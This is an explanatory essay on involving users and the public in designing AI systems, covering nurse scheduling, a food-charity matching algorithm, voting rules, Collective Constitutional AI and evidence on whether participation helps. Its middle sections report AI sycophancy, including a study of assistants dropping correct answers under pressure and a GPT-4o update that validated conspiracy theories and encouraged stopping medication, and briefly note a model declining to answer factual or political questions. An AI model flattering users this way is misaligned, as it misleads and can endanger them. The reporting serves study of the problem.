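### Who decides?

Designers can use the same workshop in user-centred design and participatory design, but the two traditions differ in who makes the decisions. In user-centred design, designers study users' needs and test ideas with users, but remain what Ekstrand and colleagues call the "arbiters" of the result. In participatory design, users share the decisions.

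The American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers using this method identify everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, and find out which of their values are at stake. They then examine how each technical feature supports or harms those values. In a hospital, they are more likely to consider patients than designers running a project with the nurses' union would be. But the method does not by itself give patients or nurses any power over the design, so the design team may still settle conflicts between the two groups.

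*Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) describes an app the researchers designed for a German retirement community with about 45 care workers. The workers hoped for more control over their shifts, and the planners hoped to save time. The researchers interviewed five people about which parts of scheduling they enjoyed, wrote short stories about those moments and asked the interviewees to correct them. Team leaders, for example, enjoyed the puzzle of fitting a schedule together, but the researchers decided that the workers' autonomy mattered more. This decision favoured the workers, but the researchers made it, and only one of the five interviewees was a worker with no planning duties.

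Power is still unequal in participatory design. Ekstrand and colleagues describe how the project leader usually chooses the team and divides the resources, while designers make the technical decisions. Users influence these decisions mainly through what they do with the prototypes.

### A scheduling system from start to finish

If a hospital considering an AI scheduling system wants its nurses to share the decisions throughout, it should involve them before it talks to vendors, while it is still deciding whether to build anything. Managers and nurses would look at what is wrong with the present roster and ask whether software would fix it. If the hospital has already signed a contract, the nurses can only discuss how to adapt to the system.

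Next, somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens when participants disagree. The wards could elect representatives, with places reserved for night staff, part-timers and a patients' advocate. The hospital would have to pay the representatives for their time and say in advance which decisions need their consent.

The group would then study how scheduling works now by watching head nurses and reading old rosters. It would use this to decide which parts of the head nurses' knowledge belong in the software. Some of that knowledge may be too personal to record, such as who is going through a divorce, so a person would have to keep handling those parts of the scheduling.

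The group then sets the system's rules and goals by deciding what it may never do, what it may trade off, and how much each goal counts. The group can build on earlier work. For example, in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, Holton, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) worked with nurses and midwives in the Australian state of Victoria to develop principles for rosters. The state branch of the nurses' and midwives' union was among the institutions involved.

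Prototypes help the group decide how much the software should do by itself. The group could print a trial roster for a past month and act out what happens when someone calls in sick at six in the morning. The Taiwanese system produces whole schedules. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that suggests one change at a time, which a planner can accept or decline. Nurses could also enter their own shifts and let the software check them.

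Before testing the tool on real wards, the group has to agree on what would count as failure and who can stop the trial. If it defines failure only after the results are in, managers may judge the tool by the hours saved and nurses by the weekends lost.

At launch, different people may control different decisions. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* describes hospitals that decided for themselves which wards would use the software and how much training to give. The wards set rules such as the number of night shifts, employees entered the shifts they wanted, and the head nurse approved the final roster.

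The last decision, which should come up regularly, is whether to keep the system, change it or switch it off. Uhde and colleagues followed their app for nine months and found that workers used it less if they worried about their standing in the group or liked to live spontaneously. Workers also had their own ways of avoiding conflicts over shifts, and the researchers recommended that designers support these habits instead of treating free days as prizes to compete for. It would have been hard to learn this in a workshop, before anyone had used the app to plan a real month.

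### What AI makes harder

Designers can use a cardboard box as a mock-up of a printer because they know what the printer will do. An AI model is harder to mock up because its behaviour emerges from training, and even its developers may not know how it will treat an unusual case. For example, nurses could agree that a system should predict staff absences and later discover that it has learned to predict them for anyone who once had a long illness. They would not have discussed this rule during the design because nobody chose it.

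Users can also misunderstand a model even when its interface looks clear. Rollwagen and colleagues' prototype predicted the need for care and the number of absences over the next 30 days, with a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. An experienced planner had helped shape the forecasts in a co-design session. The researchers then tested the prototype on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom made schedules at work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the staff scored at least 0.94 at finding days that needed action, but 0.31 at finding the days with the least certain absence forecast, although the screen offered an explanation of the band. Adding a view of how accurate past forecasts had been raised the lower score to 0.50, but it did not help them with a similar question about care.

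The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Lower confidence may be sensible when a forecast is uncertain, but less so when people have misread the uncertainty. Participants accepted almost the same number of the system's suggestions with explanations (4.5 out of six) as without (4.4). With explanations, they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the roster, which could mean that they understood the advice sooner or checked it less. The uncertainty bands were drawn by hand for the test, so even this prototype could not show users how a real model's uncertainty would behave.

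Letting people try a model seems to help. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), participants prompted a generative model before they designed anything, which gave them a concrete idea of how it could affect their work. But a trial shows only a small sample of what a model can do, and it does not show what the model will do in a rare emergency.

AI systems also change after release. When a vendor updates the model or the hospital retrains it on new data, behaviour that nurses had tested and accepted may disappear. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, conclude that people cannot finish designing such a system at the start and have to keep monitoring and renegotiating it. A ward could do part of this by keeping a set of difficult past rosters and rerunning them after every update.

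Elmqvist and colleagues think participation works best on systems that developers build on top of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that can cost more than a billion dollars to train. A hospital and its nurses can shape the local data, the rules and the interface, but they have little influence over the underlying model. Shaping that model would require a way to combine the judgements of far more people. Bødker and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem at the Danish labour inspection service, where they could adapt standard software but not design it from scratch. They concluded that somebody had to look after the system as a whole, in addition to the work of solving local problems.

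### Finding participants and keeping them

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 AI projects found their participants. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. Researchers usually started the process, most often by contacting an organisation such as a charity. Some left out people who were harder to reach, such as patients when the tool was for health workers. Recruiting through organisations is efficient, but it easily misses people who don't have one.

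Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. One said a colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another regretted leaving out a group whose inclusion might have added years to the project, and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Three of the five said algorithms they had made for non-profits were no longer in use after the handover. Five people are too few to show how common this is, and Kim and colleagues did not interview the non-profits. Still, the researchers' accounts suggest that a project should budget for maintenance as well as workshops.

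*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with projects for the general public. In two workshops, one with eight people and one with six, participants finished stories about AI agents and built models of the agents from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. The organisers began with a short introduction to AI because people did not agree on what words such as "agent" meant, but they worried that this introduction would push participants towards the organisers' views.

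The workshops produced 14 imagined agents. The organisers then asked 43 people from government, industry and other organisations to judge which were feasible and by when. The original participants were not there, so they could not explain what they had meant or learn why an idea would not work. Schneiders and colleagues now think the same people should stay involved from the first idea onwards. But bringing in new people each time lets more of the public take part, and few people can give up their evenings for a year.

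### Do users who can build software still need designers?

In 2000, Bødker and colleagues suggested that designers ask again how people could design their own systems. Designing one's own system is now much more practical because AI can write a working program from a plain-language description. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this way of programming "vibe coding" in February 2025. Clinicians with little or no coding experience have used it to make health apps. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) calls this promising, "although with important caveats".

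Prompting makes cooperative prototyping much faster. A nurse can describe a change to the roster screen and try it minutes later, without waiting for a programmer. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes a co-design process in which people with and without design experience used generative AI to turn their needs into working prototypes. It also notes that seeing several alternatives can broaden people's ideas but makes them harder to compare.

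People who can build a tool may still not know what to ask for. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) reports earlier evidence that inexperienced students write vaguer prompts than advanced ones. Better models can fill in more of what a prompt leaves out, but this leaves more of the design choices to the model. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), which examined six widely used tools, warns that people without design training have reasons to accept whatever design the tool offers first. A good designer would ask a nurse who wants "a fair roster" what she means by fair. Without that question, she may get a program that gives everyone the same number of nights, and never learn that it could have counted fatigue or childcare instead.

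A nurse probably doesn't need a designer for a tool that only she uses, because she can change or delete it if it is clumsy. An app that stores patients' data or calculates doses is different, because her mistakes could hurt someone else. If fifty nurses share a roster, each could now build a working prototype that suits her. They would no longer need a designer to write the program, but they would need someone to help them compare the prototypes, test them on difficult months and notice who had not been consulted. An experienced nurse or a union official could learn to do much of this.

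## How can many people's judgements be built into an AI model?

Fifty nurses who have each built a prototype roster can compare and debate their prototypes. A larger or more scattered group can't easily do that, so somebody has to combine its members' judgements with a formula. Two research projects worked out detailed ways to do this, one for a food charity's matching algorithm and the other for a chatbot.

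### A matching algorithm for donated food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches food that shops have close to expiry with organisations that can take it, and finds volunteers to deliver it. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the food, often because they were the convenient choice. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but it favours wealthier areas, where more of the donors are. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked the people involved how an algorithm should balance distance against need.

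The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session over a year. The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors for the algorithm to consider, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation.

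Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. From these answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. People do not always answer consistently, so the method assumes each answer contains some random error and finds the weights that best fit all of them. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.5 for travel time and 0.8 for poverty, both measured from 0 to 1. A nearby organisation with 0.2 for travel and 0.3 for poverty scores 0.14 (−0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). A distant one with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.42, so this volunteer's model sends the food there.

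Participants could also write their own scoring rules. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78%. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model to represent them. One man chose his handwritten rules even though they matched his answers less often (76% against 90%), because he thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices. A staff member found that her written rules favoured poorer areas while her comparisons favoured short trips. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was more practical. What people seem to want therefore depends partly on how they are asked.

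For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Dividing these shares within each group gave a staff member about 15 votes out of 100, someone from a recipient organisation three and a donor fewer than two. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

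The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018. The half of the recipient organisations that got the least would have received about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 100 when one organisation receives everything, would have fallen from 68 to 42. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have dropped from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

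This was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as recipients' opening hours. Lee and colleagues planned to try the algorithm in daily use afterwards. They did not compare it with an algorithm designed by experts alone. The participants' rule did better than the dispatchers' habits, but a competent engineer told to spread the food more evenly might have done as well.

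Participation had gaps. All but one of the participants who gave demographic information were white. The people who ate the food had no models of their own, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Eight of the 23 models used to vote in the test belonged to people who left before the session in which participants checked and approved a model.

Seeing each other's models affected how participants regarded one another. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many did not. One volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

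### The voting rule affects who wins

The project used the Borda count to combine the rankings, which gives each option points for its place on each person's list. With three options, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. If three people rank X over Y over Z, and two people rank Y over Z over X, then Y wins with seven points to X's six and Z's two, although three of the five people put X first.

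| Option | First choices | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

X wins on first choices, 3 to 2, but Y wins the Borda count, 7 to 6. Both results are defensible. A majority likes X best, but two people like it least, and nobody puts Y last.

The result also depends on which options are on the list. If somebody removes Z, which was nobody's first choice, X beats Y by 3 to 2 under either rule. Group weights can change the winner too. If the two people who put Y first belonged to a group whose votes counted double, Y would also win on first choices, 4 to 3. The rule, the list of options and the group weights are therefore all design decisions. Participants in Pittsburgh helped to set the weights, but the researchers chose the Borda count. When they discussed it with participants, three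 had trouble thinking of an alternative.

### Rules for a chatbot

A food charity makes one kind of decision, so each person's model can rank the options every time. But a chatbot gets questions nobody has anticipated, so asking people to vote on general rules is more practical. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to help govern AI, tried this in 2023.

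They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a language model to follow written principles. The principles, or "constitution", are instructions for choosing between two possible answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training makes the model more likely to give answers that fit them. Anthropic had written the constitution for its Claude models itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

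*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers replaced an AI model's constitution with one from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a website based on Polis, a program for large online discussions, to agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not achieve.

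That last category required some judgement. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent that can send email could make such a report, so the statement would now be worth putting to a vote.

The researchers then had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two estimates. They call the result "group-aware consensus", and it is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. If the groups had 700 and 300 members, a statement that 99% of the large group and 70% of the small group accepted would have about 90% support overall but score 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group accepted would have less support overall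 but score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula weakens the majority's power, but it protects only the groups that Polis finds. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and pass easily.

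The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which made training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare. Chance probably affected which statements got in, because each received only about 139 votes on average. If 85% of people would accept a statement, the share of 139 voters who accepted it could easily be six points too high or too low.

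The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

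The models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and of school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. Human raters made 500 comparisons and found no significant difference in helpfulness. Another score differed barely significantly, but it is labelled harmlessness in one place in the paper and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

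Some differences between the models seemed to follow from the rules. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But on surveys of political opinion, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, apparently because it more often refused to take a side. A model can follow the public's wishes without reflecting the public's opinions, because many people want a chatbot to stay neutral on politics.

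Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow a particular principle. The participants did not discuss the rules with each other or see examples of what the rules would do. They also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict, so that was left to the trained model. The researchers found little polarisation, which is encouraging, but a vote on general rules may miss much disagreement, because people can agree that a chatbot should be "unbiased" and still disagree about almost every case.

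### What approval ratings measure

Developers also learn from users without asking them to set any rules. Users rate answers or pick the better of two, and companies record how long conversations last. This feedback is cheap to collect and, unlike a vote on principles, captures reactions to real answers. But developers still decide how to interpret it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether high ratings are a good guide to reliability by studying sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter people and agree with them. They used standing instructions to produce three versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" assistant that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A fourth version had no special instructions.

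When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. On questions without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had barely affected the model's knowledge.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the assistants, including whether a four-day working week should be standard. The objective assistant averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. The objective assistant also scored lower on satisfaction than the other three, and lower on trust than the ordinary version. Ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, although the ordinary version was almost seven times as likely to hold on to a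 correct answer. Usage data would not have distinguished the assistants either, because people exchanged about the same number of messages with all four.

Another 198 people used the assistants to improve two emails they had written, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours. Those who used the objective assistant added more words, but the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI. This task may have been too easy to reveal any harm from the flattering assistants.

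A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the most reliable assistant. The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its manner. If so, the ratings are useful, because a designer could make the assistant more tactful without making it less accurate.

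People also give different answers when asked what they want in general than when they rate a model's responses. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. The rules that Americans wrote for Anthropic's experiment also asked for honest answers. This is a reason to ask people for rules as well as ratings, though people may endorse honesty in a survey and still resent it in conversation. For example, a nurse might reasonably want an assistant that challenges her about a drug dose, but rate it lower when it does.

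### One model with very many uses

Lee and colleagues could list the groups involved in food donation, though they left one out. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. The same model may help a student with an essay, draft a doctor's notes and run inside a hospital's scheduling system, where it affects patients and nurses, who may not know it is there. People will also find new uses for it after its release.

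Finding the few people whom a use of the model seriously affects is harder than surveying a large population. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a country's people who hold an opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the country has five million people or 300 million. But if a use seriously affects one person in 10,000, that sample will probably include none of them. A developer could recruit such people deliberately, but only after learning that they exist.

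A principle can also suit one use and not another. People might want a chatbot to avoid political opinions but want a contract-checking tool to be blunt. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, assume for now that each use of a general-purpose system must be authorised independently. This would let the hospital's nurses and patients vote on the scheduler without deciding how the model writes poetry. But holding a separate vote on every use would take a lot of work, and some uses would presumably begin before anyone had organised one.

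### Where a vote could enter development

Bachmann and colleagues use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. They argue that the public could have a say at many stages besides the final tuning of a model's behaviour. People could decide whether to build a system for a given purpose, what kinds of data to use, how to label the data when annotators disagree, what kind of model to build, what to train it for and whether the result is good enough to release. After release, they could set rules for which outside sources the system consults.

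Different stages call for different voting methods. Suppose five people propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% as the highest error rate they will accept in a system that filters job applications. The average is 6.2%, but the median (the middle proposal) is 3%. If the last person exaggerates and says 50%, the average rises to 12.2%, but the median stays at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median for this reason.

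Choosing a constitution is like electing a committee, because voters select a set of principles rather than a single winner. Some committee elections give each group seats in proportion to its size. Under that rule, a fifth of the voters might choose 19 of 95 principles. This would protect minorities better than choosing only principles that nearly everyone accepts. But contradictory principles could leave a model with no clear instruction, whereas committee members who disagree can take a vote.

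The theory also provides tests for a finished system. One test is whether anyone gets a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. A tester could run a chatbot with and without a group's stated preferences and count how often the group would have done better to say nothing. Another test is whether the same group keeps losing over a long series of decisions, like the nurses whose requests the scheduler denied slightly more often.

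Bachmann and colleagues have not tried any of this on a real system, and they leave open who should vote at each stage. They admit that most people will need expert advice or representatives for technical choices, and that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. They also suggest that the public should decide how much weight each group gets, but someone would still have to decide how to count the votes in that decision.

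### OpenAI's experiments with public input

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how people might democratically choose rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to the news site Rappler, one winning team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more if it combined AI with other steps, such as experts editing the proposals or a final vote. The team's participants also became more likely to think that the public could help guide AI.

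OpenAI later ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

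OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences and OpenAI had chosen the requests.

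Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI had a fair reason for reviewing the results. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation might let someone manipulate people on a large scale. Specialists may be more likely to notice this. But if the company can reject any proposal for any reason, it still makes the decision, and participants are only consulted.

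In March 2026, staff from different parts of OpenAI still approved the final text of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes. Anthropic's experiment produced a model for research, and Huang and colleagues say their method does not cover decisions about how an AI company is run. Neither company was bound by the public's input. Bachmann and colleagues write that a few people make most of the important design choices across the industry.

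### Reports after release

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it had become absurdly agreeable. It validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that the company noticed the problem largely because so many people posted about it on social media. A fault that affects fewer people, or that people are less inclined to post about, could easily go unnoticed.

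Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system for collecting complaints about AI products. People affected by a product, including those who had not used it, would report experiences that seemed wrong to them. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern was strong enough. The United States already does this for vaccines, and officials investigate when reports of a side effect become more common than its usual rate would predict. Dai and colleagues know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

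With reporting, nobody has to list everyone affected in advance, because people come forward after something has happened to them. Reports can also reveal a pattern that no individual could see. One rejected loan applicant cannot tell whether a bank's algorithm discriminates, but a few hundred reports might show that, among applicants with sound finances, it rejects Black applicants more often than others. However, a patient is unlikely to report a scheduling program she has never heard of.

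How reports are used depends on who collects them. A developer can withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did, but it can also ignore complaints about a feature that makes money. Dai and colleagues studied a hospital system that collected clinicians' reports about an AI program for writing medical notes. A hospital system like this can warn its staff that the program makes mistakes with certain prescriptions and ask the vendor to correct them. A non-profit outside the company could use reports of discrimination as evidence for a lawsuit, but it could not change the model.

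## Does involving users produce better tools?

Time that nurses spend in design workshops is time away from patients. The hospital may get that time back if participation makes the scheduling system better, but "better" can mean several things. The system might save staff time (productivity) or produce rosters with fewer gaps and fewer broken rest rules (quality). Nurses might also be willing to use it (acceptance), or it might leave them less tired (working conditions). A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. Nurses might happily use a system that makes poor rosters, much as people gave a flattering chatbot higher ratings than a more accurate one.

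A convincing test would randomly split a few dozen hospitals into two equal groups with the same budget. Nurses would share the design decisions in one group, and experts alone would make them in the other. Researchers would then track all the outcomes for a year or two. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, so most of the evidence is less direct.

### Three German factories

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD paper, offers partial evidence that involving users produces better tools. It describes a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The experiment simulated algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks or monitoring performance. The researchers could alter the simulated system to change both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers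 and managers discussed the system's design with representatives of the works council, which German employees elect to speak for them. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and also improve the jobs.

This agreement is some evidence that the design was good, since managers had a reason to reject a design they expected to reduce output, and workers had a reason to reject one that made their jobs worse. But people can be wrong about how a system will perform, especially one they know only from a simulation. Experts who had studied the same jobs might also have found the design on their own. Milanez asks for further experiments with more participants and in other industries and countries.

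The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) state the result more strongly in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, writing that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. They omit that the participants were judging a simulated system. A nurse and her manager can also agree in a meeting that a new roster will save time and let everyone sleep better, but they can only find out whether it does by using it.

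Consultation may also go less well in an ordinary firm. A policy brief on Germany from the research project INCODING describes two companies that use algorithmic management, an industrial firm and a delivery service. Both systems raised productivity through better coordination. The industrial firm's software changed the order in which workers did jobs without making the work more intense, while the delivery service's app did affect how hard its drivers worked. Neither company's works council was able to analyse and shape the technology. Such a council could easily agree to a system without knowing how it would affect the pace of work.

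### Decades of software projects

Researchers have studied user participation in ordinary software projects for much longer than in AI projects. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies in a meta-analysis. They found that participation brought minimal to moderate benefits, and that it improved users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. Earlier research on participation in management generally had found a similar effect on attitudes but a larger effect on productivity.

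He and King recommend different kinds of participation for different goals. If a hospital mainly wants nurses to accept a system, it should involve them in ways that make them care about it. If it wants higher productivity, it should make sure developers learn what nurses know about the work. Letting every nurse vote on the app's layout might help with acceptance, but it would not teach developers why a head nurse never puts two beginners on the same night shift.

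Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) found more encouraging results in a later review, *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* They collected 133 correlations between user participation and system success from 86 studies. Of these, 123 (92%) were positive, meaning that more participation went with greater success.

These 133 correlations include 42 for what the researchers call user involvement, meaning how important and personally relevant a system seems to the user. Unsurprisingly, people who think a system matters to them also tend to like it. The researchers use participation to mean doing something, such as leading the project team, choosing software or estimating costs, and it accounts for 55 of the correlations.

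| Outcome | Positive correlations with participation | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 28 | 1 |
| Use of the system | 8 | 0 |
| Quality of the system | 9 | 0 |
| Finishing on time and within budget | 5 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 1 | 0 |

More than half of these results concern satisfaction, so the evidence is strongest on whether users like a system. All nine correlations with quality are positive. The results for time and budget are mixed, with correlations ranging from −0.47 to 0.51 across all the ways of involving users in development. One research team found that participation made it harder to keep to the schedule and budget, while another found that it helped a great deal.

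The 92% figure is less conclusive than it sounds because Abelein and colleagues counted only statistically significant correlations. Suppose researchers look for a link between participation and success in 100 projects and find a positive link in 37, a negative link in three and no significant link in 60. Then 37 of the 40 significant results (92.5%) are positive, even though most projects showed no significant link. The more modest conclusion by He and King is probably a better guide to the size of the benefit.

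Even a strong correlation would not prove that participation caused the success. A well-run project with enough money can afford to invite users and is also more likely to produce good software. Managers may pick enthusiasts, who would have liked the system anyway. When the same people report both their participation and their satisfaction, those who are pleased with the result may remember having had more influence than they did. Correlations can also make participation look worse than it is. A manager whose project is failing may call in users to rescue it, and participation will then be correlated with delay without having caused it.

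### Surveys of AI at work

The evidence on AI in workplaces has the same problem. The OECD's *AI and work* summarises surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Both groups were generally very positive about AI's effects on performance and working conditions, though workers also worried about losing their jobs. Workers had better outcomes where employers trained them and consulted them about AI.

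This link could appear even if consultation did nothing, because good employers may be more likely to consult their workers. Suppose 80% of workers are content at each of 100 good employers and 40% at each of 100 bad ones, whether or not they are consulted. If 80 of the good employers and 20 of the bad ones consult their workers, an average of 72% of workers will be content at employers that consult, compared with 48% at those that don't.

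| Firms | Good employers | Bad employers | Share of workers content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult workers | 80 | 20 | 72% |
| Do not consult workers | 20 | 80 | 48% |

If all the firms are the same size, 72% of workers in a survey would be content at firms that consult them, compared with 48% at firms that do not. A researcher could narrow this gap by comparing firms with similar pay, staff turnover and unions, but some of what makes an employer good is hard to measure.

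"Consultation" may also mean different things. In an OECD survey on algorithmic management, more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries most often reported that nobody was clearly accountable when the software made a wrong decision, followed by being unable to follow its logic. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points out that 63% of the firms said they consulted workers, but that they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest, but the point is fair. A hospital, for example, might consult its head nurses but not the people who work nights.

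TUAC also cites Nordic evidence, consistent with the other surveys, that algorithmic management does less harm to workers who have substantial influence over company decisions. But these workers often also have strong unions and secure jobs, either of which could protect them from bad software.

Another difficulty is that studying only successful projects can't show whether involving users helps. MIT researchers found in a working paper, according to a USA Today report relayed by MIT News, that the most successful uses of generative AI consistently involved frontline workers from the start. They also say that productivity and job quality rise when employees help define the problem and redesign the work. They may well be right. But if nine out of ten successful projects involved frontline workers and nine out of ten failed projects did too, involving them would have made no difference.

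### Fitting AI to people without consulting them

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, because chance determines who gets which treatment. In one of the few on AI at work, Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*) tested whether salespeople at a multinational pharmaceutical company did better when the company tailored how they worked with an AI tool to the way they think.

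The researchers divided the salespeople into "adaptors", who, roughly speaking, prefer to improve established methods, and "innovators", who prefer to look for new ones. One group received the tool along with working procedures, training, incentives and decision-making authority suited to their style. A second group received the same tool without this tailoring, and a control group worked as usual.

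Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* reports that salespeople with the tailored version booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers, and sold 16% more, than a control group without AI. Those with the standard version booked 20% fewer meetings and sold 20% less than the control group. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the standard version had left people confused about their role.

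The salespeople got this benefit without taking part in the design. The researchers classified them and decided what would suit each type, so careful experts can apparently fit a tool to its users without handing over any decisions. The result also shows how much a company can lose when nobody tries to fit the tool to its users.

The experiment did not compare expert tailoring with participation. If the company had asked the salespeople, they might have suggested the same arrangements or better ones, or they might have asked for whatever they were used to. Because the tailoring changed four things together, it is hard to know whether the training or the authority mattered more. A hospital that wanted to copy the method would at least have to find out how its nurses like to work, and asking them is an easy way to start.

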